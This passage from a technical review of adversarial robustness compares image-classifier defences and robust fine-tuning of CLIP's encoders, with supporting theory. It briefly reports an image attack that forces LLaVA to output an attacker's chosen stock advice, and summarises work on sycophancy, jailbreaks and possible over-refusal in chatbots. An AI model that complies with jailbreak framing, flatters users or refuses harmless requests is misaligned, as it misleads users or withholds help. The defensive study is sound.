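Xue and colleagues compare whole curves, varying γ for their method and the weight for ordinary averaging, which is the right design, but the robustness they measured is hard to accept. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 reached 86.6% clean accuracy and 74.4% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, while averaging reached 82.4% and 47.0%. That would put a small network trained without extra images above the best AutoAttack result on RobustBench. At 32/255, four times the budget, their method still scored 70.3% under PGD, and averaging fell only to 38.8%. The stronger Auto-PGD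 attack reduced their method's accuracy at 8/255 to 63.0%. The most likely explanation is that PGD was too weak against these networks, perhaps because their gradients were misleading. On CIFAR-100, where the attacks included AutoAttack, the method's advantage was smaller.

### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

Yatong Bai and colleagues combine the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one at test time, rather than training one network for both clean and robust accuracy. A simple version averages their class probabilities, with weight α on the robust network and 1 − α on the ordinary one.

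Suppose that under the worst attack the robust network still gives the correct class a lead of m over every other class. At worst, the attacker makes the ordinary network certain of a wrong class. The correct class then leads by at least αm − (1 − α) in the mixture, so the prediction survives if

m > (1 − α)/α.

With α = 0.6, the required lead is (1 − α)/α ≈ 0.67. The same threshold applies when the robust network misclassifies a clean image and the ordinary network is right and almost certain. The mixture is then right as long as the robust network favors the wrong class by less than (1 − α)/α. Mixing therefore works well when the robust network is more confident in its correct answers under attack than in its mistakes on clean images.

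Changing α traces a trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy without retraining. The CIFAR-100 gain of *MixedNUTS*, described earlier, came from a more elaborate mixture of this kind, which shifted the attainable curve but required running two networks.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) averages the parameters of two networks rather than their outputs, so the result is a single network of normal size. One network trains on clean images and the other on attacked ones. A third set of parameters is a slow running average of the two. After 75 epochs, both networks restart from this average every few epochs, which keeps them similar enough to combine.

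Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, observe that successful attacks on adversarially trained networks change the class scores less, on average, than failed attacks do. They infer that training suppresses the effect of perturbations too strongly on the images that remain vulnerable, and leaves the boundary too close to them. A simpler explanation is that images near the boundary need only a small change in score to cross it. Wang and Liu add a penalty that lets the scores change under attack but encourages them to change evenly, so that the scores halfway between the clean and attacked images are the average of the scores for those two images.

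*Robust Alignment* combines the weaker perturbations for images near the boundary, described earlier, with a related penalty. It alters an image in two ways, for example by cropping, and attacks both versions. It then penalizes the model if its prediction on a blend of the attacked versions differs from the same blend of its predictions on the unattacked versions.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

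| Method | ResNet-18 or PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet-32-10 or 34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, as run for *Generalist++* | 84.3% / 44.4% | 87.3% / 46.1% |
| Adversarial training with weight averaging | 83.5% / 49.9% | 87.7% / 52.7% |
| ReBAT (2023) | 82.1% / 50.7% | 85.3% / 54.8% |
| Wang and Liu, added to ReBAT | 82.6% / 51.0% | 86.8% / 55.0% |
| *Robust Alignment*, added to ReBAT | 82.8% / 51.7% | – |
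| *Generalist++* | 89.1% / 46.1% | 91.0% / 52.9% |

Weight averaging, in the second row, uses a running average of the network's parameters taken during training. ReBAT combines it with gentler cuts in the learning rate.

The two methods built on ReBAT both have higher robust accuracy than plain weight averaging but lower clean accuracy. On the small network, *Robust Alignment* is 1.8 points higher on robust accuracy and 0.7 points lower on clean accuracy. In the same region of the β sweep, a similar loss of clean accuracy raised robust accuracy by only about half a point, so *Robust Alignment* probably improves the trade-off, but not by much. The effect of Wang and Liu's penalty is less certain. On the small network they report gains over ReBAT of 0.5 points clean and 0.3 robust, but *Robust Alignment*, which shares its first author with their paper, reports figures that reduce these gains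 to 0.2 and 0.03. On the wide network the clean gain is larger, at 1.5 points. When Wang and Liu added the penalty to MART, a relative of TRADES that concentrates on misclassified images, clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points and robust accuracy rose by only 0.3.

Both papers rank methods by the mean of clean and robust accuracy, among other scores. Moving along the trade-off curve can raise this mean without improving the method. In the sweep by Zhang and colleagues, lowering β from 5 to 3 alone raised it by almost 0.6 points. For comparison, *Robust Alignment* leads ReBAT by 0.8 points on the same score.

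*Generalist++* makes the strongest case that the usual procedure wastes clean accuracy. Its ResNet-18 has 89.1% clean accuracy and 50.0% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. In the sweep, TRADES needed a β of almost 4 to reach that robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy was then about 83%. However, the paper's baselines are weaker than they could be. It runs TRADES only at β = 1. Its run of the squared loss of Pang and colleagues has 87.7% clean and 32.7% robust accuracy, whereas they reported 83.5% and 49.4% for the same architecture. The main comparison with plain adversarial training also uses weight averaging for only one of the two methods.

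Compared with adversarial training with weight averaging, the small *Generalist++* network gains 5.6 points of clean accuracy and loses 3.8 points of robust accuracy, which could be a move along the same trade-off curve. The wide network gains 3.4 points of clean accuracy with about the same robust accuracy, which such a move would not explain. The two results come from different papers with different training settings, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On ImageNet, *Generalist++* improved on adversarial training by only 1.5 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of robust accuracy. Its wide CIFAR-10 network is still about 4 points below the 95.3% clean accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured for a similar network after ordinary training.

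## Adversarial fine-tuning without labels: method and results

The training losses described so far produce a classifier for one fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, can sort images into any classes described in words. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector called an embedding. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images with captions. This contrastive training raised the cosine similarity between each image's embedding and that of its own caption, and lowered the similarity between the image's embedding and those of other captions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths.

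CLIP classifies an image by comparing the image's embedding with the embeddings of texts such as "a photo of a cat", one for each class. It predicts the class k with the largest cos(φ(x), ψ(t_k)), where x is the image, φ is the image encoder, ψ is the text encoder and t_1, …, t_K are the class texts. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on those particular classes.

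CLIP is as fragile as other ordinary networks. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that its average accuracy on 13 image datasets was 73.1% on clean images and 0.0% under an ℓ∞ attack at 2/255. Adversarial training from scratch on hundreds of millions of images would take a great deal of computation, so researchers instead fine-tune the image encoder, starting from its trained parameters and training briefly on attacked images. They usually leave the text encoder unchanged.

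### Class labels or original embeddings as targets

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced a supervised method called TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). It applies ordinary adversarial training to CLIP's zero-shot classifier for a labelled dataset such as ImageNet:

min over φ of Σ_i max over ‖z − x_i‖_∞ ≤ ε of −log( exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_{y_i}))) / Σ_k exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_k))) ).

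The attacker looks for an image z near x_i whose embedding matches the correct class text poorly, and training then moves that embedding back towards the text. Mao and colleagues report that the method raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 datasets not used in fine-tuning.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this objective. It uses only the texts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so fine-tuning can distort an embedding's relation to every other text. It also depends only on angles, so the lengths of the embeddings can change arbitrarily. Length doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it does affect many larger systems that use CLIP's image encoder.

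Their alternative, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), needs neither labels nor texts. Let φ_orig be a frozen copy of the original encoder. FARE solves

min over φ of Σ_i max over ‖z − x_i‖_∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x_i)‖₂².

The attacker now tries to move the embedding as far as possible from the clean image's original embedding, and training reduces that distance. Because the attacker may choose z = x_i, a small loss also means that the clean image nearly keeps its original embedding. FARE's reference stays fixed throughout training, which makes it closer in this respect to robust self-training than to TRADES, where the reference changes as the network trains.

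Schlarmann and colleagues ran each method for two passes through ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per image. Each run took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. FARE used the images but not their labels.

### How far an embedding can move before the prediction changes

FARE keeps embeddings close in distance, while zero-shot classification depends on cosines. A theorem by Schlarmann and colleagues connects the two. Let u be an image's original embedding and v its embedding after fine-tuning. For any text t,

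|cos(v, ψ(t)) − cos(u, ψ(t))| ≤ 2‖v − u‖₂ / max(‖u‖₂, ‖v‖₂).

The proof is short:

1. Let û and v̂ be u and v scaled to length 1. A cosine is the inner product of two such unit vectors, so the change in the cosine is the inner product of the text's unit vector with v̂ − û. This is at most the length of v̂ − û.
2. Write û − v̂ as (u − v)/‖u‖ + (v/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖). The first part has length ‖u − v‖/‖u‖. The other has length |‖v‖ − ‖u‖|/‖u‖, which is no greater, because the lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between them. The sum is therefore at most 2‖u − v‖/‖u‖.
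3. Swapping u and v gives the same bound with ‖v‖ in the denominator, so the smaller of the two bounds holds.

Let r = ‖v − u‖/‖u‖ be the distance the embedding moves as a share of its original length, and let g be the gap between the two highest cosines. By the theorem, the highest cosine can fall by at most 2r and any other can rise by at most 2r, so the prediction stays the same if g is greater than 4r. With a gap of 0.05, this guarantee requires the embedding to move by less than 1.25% of its length. The same argument works if v is the embedding of an attacked image, so a small enough FARE loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation changes CLIP's original prediction.

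The theorem's limit is somewhat stricter than necessary. For small movements, û and v̂ differ by about r rather than 2r, which raises the limit to 2.5%. Texts for different classes also tend to have similar embeddings, and only movement along the difference between them changes the gap. If the embeddings of two class texts have a cosine similarity of 0.7, the limit is about 6.5%.

Even this is far less than the movement in practice. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the average squared distance from the original clean embedding on 500 ImageNet images:

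| Encoder (training budget) | Clean images | Images attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE (2/255) | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE (4/255) | 47.6 | 81.9 |

FARE clearly does what its objective asks. After TeCoA, clean embeddings are further from their original positions than attacked embeddings are after FARE.

Comparing these distances with the theorem requires the length of the original embeddings, which the table does not give but which can be roughly estimated. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, found that an attack of this kind on CLIP reduces the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean embeddings to only 0.27. If that also holds here, a movement of about 30 (the square root of 903.8) implies an original length of at most about 31. FARE at 2/255 moves clean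 embeddings by about 5.7, which would be at least 18% of their original length.

The theorem therefore cannot explain why FARE preserves most of CLIP's predictions. A likelier reason is that most of the movement in the embeddings is irrelevant to the classes. This encoder's embeddings have 768 dimensions, so moving one by 18% in a random direction typically changes its cosine similarity with a given text embedding by less than 0.01.

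### Accuracy on 13 zero-shot datasets

Schlarmann and colleagues compared the methods on ViT-L/14, the large version of CLIP's image encoder. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset with the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, at 100 steps each. The full AutoAttack could lower the robust accuracies somewhat further.

| Encoder (training budget) | Clean, 13 datasets | Robust at 2/255, 13 datasets | Robust at 4/255, 13 datasets | Clean, ImageNet | Robust at 4/255, ImageNet |
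|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% |
| FARE (2/255) | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 74.2% | 16.6% |
| FARE (4/255) | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 70.4% | 33.3% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 80.2% | 37.3% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 75.2% | 44.3% |

When both are trained with the same perturbation budget, FARE loses about 7 points less clean accuracy than TeCoA. FARE trained at 4/255 has almost the same clean accuracy as TeCoA trained at 2/255, but its robust accuracy is 2.3 points higher against perturbations of 2/255 and 5.4 points higher against perturbations of 4/255. On these datasets, FARE therefore achieves a better trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

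FARE still trades clean accuracy for robustness. Doubling the perturbation radius used in its training lowers clean accuracy by 5.9 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.8 points at an attack radius of 2/255 and by 11.9 points at 4/255.

### Where FARE does worse

On ImageNet, TeCoA's robust accuracy at 4/255 is 11 points higher than FARE's when both methods train at that budget. TeCoA trained at 2/255 also has higher clean accuracy on ImageNet than the original CLIP. This is unsurprising, since it learned from ImageNet's labels and is tested on the same classes. When the classes are known in advance and labels are available, FARE leaves useful information unused.

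FARE is also less robust than TeCoA to attacks larger than those used in training. At 4/255, the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 has 20.5% robust accuracy, compared with 27.0% for TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues found the same pattern on the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder with a training budget of 1/255. FARE and TeCoA had 38.0% and 38.2% robust accuracy at 1/255, but 2.9% and 9.6% at 4/255. This may be because TeCoA training keeps widening the gap between the correct class and the others, while FARE is trained only to restore the gaps that CLIP already had.

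The averages also hide a sharp drop on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of ten kinds of land use. CLIP's clean accuracy there is 62.6%. It falls to 25.4% or 18.3% after FARE, depending on the budget, and to 26.1% or 22.5% after TeCoA. EuroSAT accounts for almost half of FARE's drop in average clean accuracy at 2/255. FARE preserves embeddings only on the images it trains on, and ImageNet contains little that resembles a satellite image, so FARE probably fails to generalise to EuroSAT. Adding unlabelled satellite images to the training set would test that explanation.

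The PCAM dataset also inflates FARE's results. The task is to tell whether a microscope image of tissue contains cancer, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. FARE trained at 4/255 has 50.0% clean accuracy and 50.2% robust accuracy (the robust figure comes from a smaller sample), probably because it gives nearly every image the same label, like the constant classifier on the striped interval. Without PCAM, its lead over TeCoA at 4/255 shrinks from 0.5 points to less than 0.1, although its lead at 2/255 remains.

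### Replacing the encoder inside a larger model

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo are language models that can answer questions about images. Both receive their images through CLIP's encoder, which stayed frozen while their developers trained the remaining parts. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced it with a robust encoder and retrained nothing. On two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks, LLaVA's average score on clean images fell from 76.2 to 71.1 with FARE at 2/255, compared with 61.6 for TeCoA at the same budget. Under attack at 4/255, the average was 1.0 with the original encoder, 20.1 with FARE and 19.0 with TeCoA. (The average mixes a captioning score with accuracy, so it is useful only for comparison.)

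They also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence of the attacker's choice, such as advice to sell one's stocks. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded on all 150 attempts at 2/255. With encoders trained by either method at 4/255, it never succeeded, even at an attack budget of 4/255. Using 500 attack steps instead of 10,000 reduced the success rate against the original encoder at 2/255 to 59.3%, so a short test would have made an undefended model look partly robust.

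### Later methods under weak and strong attacks

*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PMG-AFT, which keeps TeCoA's labels and adds two penalties. The first is the KL divergence between the class probabilities that the fine-tuned and original encoders give the attacked image. The second compares the fine-tuned encoder's probabilities for the attacked and clean images, much as TRADES does.

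The PMG-AFT paper fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on Tiny ImageNet and tested it on 16 datasets, with attack perturbations limited to 1/255. Average clean accuracy was 55.7% for PMG-AFT, 47.0% for TeCoA and 60.0% for the undefended CLIP. Average robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was 32.0% for PMG-AFT, 27.0% for TeCoA and 17.4% for CLIP. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, it fell to 17.9%, 10.3% and 1.7%, respectively. The ranking was the same under both attacks, but the PGD figures greatly overstated every model's robustness.

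Other researchers blame the short class texts used in training. Waseda and colleagues had a vision-language model write a caption of about 50 words for each ImageNet image. Their method, QT-AFT, combines FARE's distance with a contrastive loss between attacked images and captions. It needs no human labels, although the captioning model brings in knowledge from its own training. On a ViT-B/16 under AutoAttack at 4/255, QT-AFT averaged 51.6% clean and 25.8% robust accuracy over 16 datasets, compared with 50.3% and 22.4% for FARE. With class labels in place of captions, it reached 49.7% and 23.3%, so the richer text seems to help.

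On the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT had higher clean accuracy than FARE but slightly lower average robust accuracy over 12 datasets (24.7% versus 25.5%). The robust ranking again depends on PCAM, where FARE scored 48.0% both with and without an attack, while QT-AFT scored 60.7% on clean images and 28.4% under attack. Without PCAM, QT-AFT had the higher robust average (24.3% versus 23.5%).

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, attack an image's average similarity to several generated descriptions of a class instead of its similarity to a single text. They found that attacks based on one text often fail when similarity is measured against a richer set of descriptions. On six animal classes, such attacks always lowered similarity to the targeted text, but lowered one richer measure for only 64.8% of images and another for only 28.6%. Fine-tuning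 against their attack raised average robust accuracy by at least 3.85 points over earlier methods.

### Fine-tuning on web images and captions

In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's original training. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses a million image-caption pairs collected from the web. It perturbs all the images in a batch together to make them match their captions as poorly as possible, then trains the image encoder to restore the matches. A fuller version also penalizes changes in the embeddings and in their similarities to the batch's captions.

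They also retrained the earlier methods and tested them all on 14 datasets with a ViT-B/32 at 1/255. One of these methods, TGA-ZSR, uses class texts to keep the encoder's attention on the relevant parts of an attacked image.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ten-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
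| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 35.9% | 33.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 37.9% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

TGA-ZSR looks better than every method except the full version of AdvFLYP under PGD, but it has no robustness under AutoAttack. Its training probably made the gradients misleading without making the predictions stable, as happened with several earlier defences on RobustBench. The other methods lose only one or two points under AutoAttack, so their PGD results were close to correct.

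FARE has the highest clean accuracy of the fine-tuned encoders, but its robust accuracy is 11 points lower than TeCoA's. This conflicts with the ViT-B/32 results of Schlarmann and colleagues, where the two were equally robust at 1/255. The datasets differ somewhat, but it may matter more that Xing and colleagues used two attack steps in training instead of ten. Two steps may be enough for TeCoA on the zero-shot datasets. The original TeCoA encoder was trained with two, and in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests at 1/255, it and their own ten-step version both averaged 38.2% robust accuracy on those datasets. But the original had been trained for ten passes through ImageNet instead of two, and on ImageNet itself it was much less robust, at 35.8% against 53.2%.

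FARE may be more sensitive to the number of attack steps because, before fine-tuning begins, the distance in its loss is zero at the clean image, and so is the gradient. If a two-step attack starts from that image, its first step has no effect. Nobody has tested this explanation, and until someone does, FARE's robustness in the table is best read as the result of one particular training recipe.

Of AdvFLYP's two penalties, the one on embeddings is more similar to FARE. It raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. The penalty on caption similarities raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues had instead found that matching the original encoder's features made PMG-AFT worse on both measures, but they used the original encoder's features for attacked images, and those features may already be distorted.

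On ImageNet, the full version of AdvFLYP has lower clean accuracy (52.4%) than CLIP (59.8%) or PMG-AFT trained on ImageNet (61.7%). On four other datasets that share many of ImageNet's classes but have different kinds of images, AdvFLYP is slightly ahead on both clean and robust accuracy. Training on the test classes helps most when the test images also resemble the training images.

### Robust text encoders

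An attacker can also alter the text that CLIP reads. LEAF, by Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, applies FARE's objective to the text encoder. Let S be a sentence and S′ an altered version. LEAF solves

min over ψ of Σ_i max over allowed S′ of ‖ψ(S′) − ψ_orig(S_i)‖₂²,

where an allowed S′ differs from S_i by at most k inserted, deleted or replaced characters.

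Text has no small continuous changes, so PGD does not apply. During training, the attack tries a space at 50 random positions and keeps the position with the highest loss. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one with the highest loss. The attack is not allowed to create new English words, because that can change the meaning, as when "cat" becomes "car". Without this rule, replacing the original text encoder with the robust one lowered clean ImageNet accuracy from 74.7% to 65.5%, with FARE's image encoder used in both cases.

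The table shows results for ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and on AG-News, where CLIP assigns news texts to topics. The image evaluation uses the same two Auto-PGD attacks as before at 2/255. The text attack, Charmer, searches more thoroughly than LEAF's training attack but can change only one character.

| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | AG-News, clean | AG-News, robust |
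|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| FARE | Original | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Original | LEAF | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| FARE | LEAF | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

With FARE's image encoder, LEAF raises robust accuracy on text by 18.7 points and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.7. Image classification accuracy falls by about 2 points, because it depends on both encoders and LEAF slightly moves the embeddings of the class texts. On the larger ViT-H/14, LEAF does not lower clean accuracy on ImageNet, but it lowers robust accuracy from 48.4% to 46.3%.

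Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and did not test an attacker who alters an image and a text together. Such an attacker could combine two small movements of the embeddings that are each harmless alone.

### Ordinary fine-tuning also reduces robustness

In all these experiments, the image encoder stays fixed once it is robust, but many users fine-tune a pretrained encoder on their own labelled data. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked how robustness changes during such fine-tuning, without any adversarial training. They fine-tuned 231 models from an ordinary vision transformer, using seven methods that ranged from updating only the last layer to updating the whole model.

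On Caltech-256, a set of everyday object photographs, clean accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy at 1/255 rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10%. Part of the early rise is automatic, because robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which starts near zero with a new classifier. The later fall is more informative because clean accuracy was still improving slightly while boundary error grew. This fits the idea that the model first reuses robust features from pretraining and then adds fragile ones.

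The fall was steeper on tasks with finer distinctions, such as telling 200 bird species apart, than on CIFAR-10. Updating only the bias terms, the constants added in each layer, gave the best trade-off curves on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Inserting small trainable modules into the network worked best on the harder datasets. Updating all the parameters gave below-average curves on most datasets.

Li and colleagues tested only with 15-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, an undefended network might lose most of its remaining 10% or 25% accuracy, as CLIP did in the tests of PMG-AFT, so the rise and fall are more reliable than the levels. Li and colleagues also did not start from a robust encoder, so their results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning could undo some of the robustness gained from FARE but do not measure how much.

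### Consistency training for language models

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to chatbots. The perturbation is extra text in the prompt. A user's hint at a wrong answer can make a model agree with it (sycophancy), and a misleading story around a harmful request can make the model comply (a jailbreak). Consistency training teaches the model to respond to the altered prompt as it responds to the clean one.

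Two methods train a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the clean one. Bias-augmented consistency training records the model's own answer to the clean prompt and trains it to give that answer to the altered prompt. Activation consistency training matches the model's internal activations on the two prompts, which makes it more similar to FARE. Neither method requires human-written answers, but both rely on the model responding well to the clean prompt.

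Because the targets come from the model's own behaviour on clean prompts, the training does not directly push it to change its ordinary answers, much as a small FARE loss keeps clean embeddings close to their original values. Ordinary performance could still drop if the model began to refuse harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks.

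## Which supervised results hold when the labels are removed

FARE keeps the embedding of an attacked image close to φ_orig(x), the frozen original encoder's embedding of the clean image. Most theory of the trade-off assumes that the target is a class label, which can be noisy, whereas φ_orig(x) is an exact function of the image. Arguments that rely on label noise therefore have to change, but arguments that never use the label do not.

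### Two distances instead of two errors

With labels, robust error is clean error plus boundary error. Without them, the triangle inequality gives a similar split. For any allowed perturbed image z,

‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ_orig(x)‖ + ‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖.

The first term on the right is the clean distortion, which is how far fine-tuning has moved the clean image's embedding. The second is the sensitivity, which is how far the attack moves the new embedding. The two movements can partly cancel, so the left side can be smaller than their sum. If the left side is at most s for every allowed z, the distortion is at most s and the sensitivity is at most 2s. A small FARE loss therefore guarantees that both are small.

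In Schlarmann and colleagues' measurements, more than half of FARE's remaining loss at 4/255 was present before any attack (a mean squared distance of 48 out of 82).

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, relate sensitivity to classification. They place a linear classifier with weight vectors W_j on top of an encoder. The prediction y can't change if the attack moves the embedding by less than

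min over j ≠ y of (score of y − score of j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂,

which is the distance to the nearest decision boundary.

The same proof works if the distance starts from φ_orig(x). For a fixed linear classifier, this leads to a label-free version of the inequality by Zhai and colleagues (a deduction, not a published theorem):

robust error after fine-tuning ≤ clean error before it + P(an attack can move the embedding further from φ_orig(x) than the nearest decision boundary).

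Only the clean error involves labels. The same limit applies to clean error after fine-tuning, so an encoder with a small enough FARE loss is robust and also keeps nearly the original clean accuracy. A trade-off can arise only if no encoder has a loss that small or training fails to find one.

Nern and colleagues also bound the increase in loss under attack by the average sensitivity times a factor that depends on the classifier's weights. In tests with two robust encoders and three new datasets, the bound was 12 to 55 times the actual increase. With an encoder from CIFAR-100 and a classifier for CIFAR-10, for example, the attack raised the loss by 0.74, while the bound was 8.6. A low bound does not imply high clean accuracy, because an encoder that gives every image the same embedding has zero sensitivity.

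### Conflict without noisy labels

In Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, accuracy and robustness conflict because the strong feature x₁ differs from the label 5% of the time. When a frozen encoder's output replaces the labels, the targets contain no such errors, and the original encoder matches them perfectly. Any conflict must then come from the features the original encoder uses.

In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features of mean ±0.03 and an attack budget of 0.06, an original encoder that outputs the sign of x₁ is already robust, so fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. If the original encoder instead outputs the average of the weak features, an attacker can shift its output by 0.06, for a squared loss of 0.0036. Replacing it with an encoder that outputs 0.027 times the sign of x₁ reduces the robust loss to 0.00027 but raises the clean distortion from zero to 0.00027. The accuracy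 of a classifier that uses the sign of the output then falls from 99.9% to 95%. With the same data, fine-tuning therefore reduces accuracy only if the original encoder relied on fragile features.

The pairing argument of Bhagoji and colleagues also works without labels. Suppose two images lie within 2ε of each other and their original embeddings are a distance D apart. An attacker can turn both into the same image z. An encoder's average squared loss on the pair is then at least D²/4, wherever it places φ(z).

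Conversely, if no two possible images were within 2ε of each other, an encoder could give every attacked image the original embedding of the nearest real one and have zero loss. This condition is much stricter than Yang and colleagues' condition, which concerns only images of different classes. It can't hold, because brightening a photograph very slightly gives another possible photograph. But a good robust encoder can still exist if φ_orig changes little between real images within 2ε of each other.

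Adversarial attacks move CLIP's embeddings a long way, but this does not show that robustness must reduce clean accuracy. Attacked images may be so unlike real ones that an encoder could treat the two differently and remain as accurate on clean images.

### When the original linear encoder is already optimal

Linear encoders allow an exact answer. Let the original encoder output the single number ⟨θ₀, x⟩ and the fine-tuned one ⟨θ, x⟩. FARE is then adversarial regression with a noiseless target. Setting the noise to zero in the risk formula of Javanmard and colleagues, and leaving out their division by d, gives the loss for isotropic Gaussian inputs and an ℓ2 attack:

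FARE loss = D² + 2c·ε·D·‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖²,

where D = ‖θ − θ₀‖ and c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The clean distortion is D².

For the original encoder D = 0, so its loss is ε²‖θ₀‖². Only shorter weights can reduce this. Shortening them by a small amount t has two main effects:

- The last term falls by about 2ε²t‖θ₀‖.
- The middle term rises by about 2cεt‖θ₀‖, because D is now t.

The change therefore helps only if ε is greater than c. Since the loss is convex, if small changes don't help, larger ones can't either. For every budget up to 0.80, the original encoder is already the most robust, so fine-tuning neither helps nor harms.

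*Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) proves this threshold and solves the problem for larger budgets. If ‖θ₀‖ = 1 and ε = 1, the best encoder halves the weights. This lowers the robust loss from 1 to 0.90 and raises the clean distortion from 0 to 0.25. Above a budget of 1.25, the best encoder always outputs zero.

With noisy targets, a little shrinkage helps at any perturbation budget because it hardly adds to the existing errors. In unsupervised fine-tuning, the original encoder has no error on clean inputs when measured against its own outputs, so any mismatch that fine-tuning introduces is a new error that an attacker can enlarge.

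The threshold of 0.80 also applies to linear encoders with more than one output. An attack on the original encoder causes the largest movement along one particular combination of outputs, and the encoder's whole loss lies in that combination. By the argument above, no change to the weights can reduce it while ε is below 0.80. (This extension is a deduction.)

### Unequal variances and ℓ∞ attacks

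The conflict returns when features have different variances. Suppose two independent features have variances of 1 and 0.01, θ₀ = (1, 1), and the ℓ2 budget is 0.3. The clean distortion is now (θ₁ − 1)² + 0.01·(θ₂ − 1)².

| Weights | Clean distortion | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), original encoder | 0 | 0.180 |
| (1, 0), second feature dropped | 0.010 | 0.148 |
| (0.975, 0.28), most robust | 0.006 | 0.135 |

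The second feature accounts for only 1% of the output's variance, but the attacker can exploit it as easily as the first. Giving it less weight improves performance under attack and only slightly worsens it on clean inputs, but cutting the weight to zero is too large a reduction.

For any covariance Σ, Xing, Zhang and Cheng show that the original weights stay optimal up to a budget of

c·‖θ₀‖ / √(θ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹θ₀).

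In the example, this is 0.112. These are losses over the whole distribution, so above the threshold no amount of data removes the conflict.

FARE defends against ℓ∞ attacks, which make a conflict more likely. *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) extends the risk formula to any covariance and attack norm by replacing ‖θ‖ with the dual norm, which is ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks. Moving the weights by a distance t can lower their ℓ1 norm by up to √s·t, where s is the number of nonzero weights in θ₀. Repeating the earlier argument for isotropic inputs gives a threshold of only 0.80/√s.

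A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If the encoder used all of them, the threshold would be about 0.002 standard deviations of a pixel value. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, a budget of 2/255 is about 0.03 standard deviations, or about 15 times the threshold. This comparison is only a rough guide because pixels in real images are strongly correlated, but it gives no reason to expect robustness without a loss of clean accuracy at the budgets used with CLIP.

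Dohmatob and Scetbon also give a simple recipe for a robust linear model, which is to choose the weights that minimise the clean distortion plus ε² times the squared dual norm. Its robust risk is within a constant factor of the best possible, with or without noise. In the two-feature example, the recipe gives weights of about (0.92, 0.10) and a robust loss of 0.146, which is 8% above the minimum.

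FARE reduced the robust loss of CLIP's encoder by about 90%, so the original encoder was far from optimal for that loss. Either it relies on many fragile features, or much of its sensitivity comes from blind spots, whose removal need not reduce accuracy.

### Part of FARE's cost is avoidable

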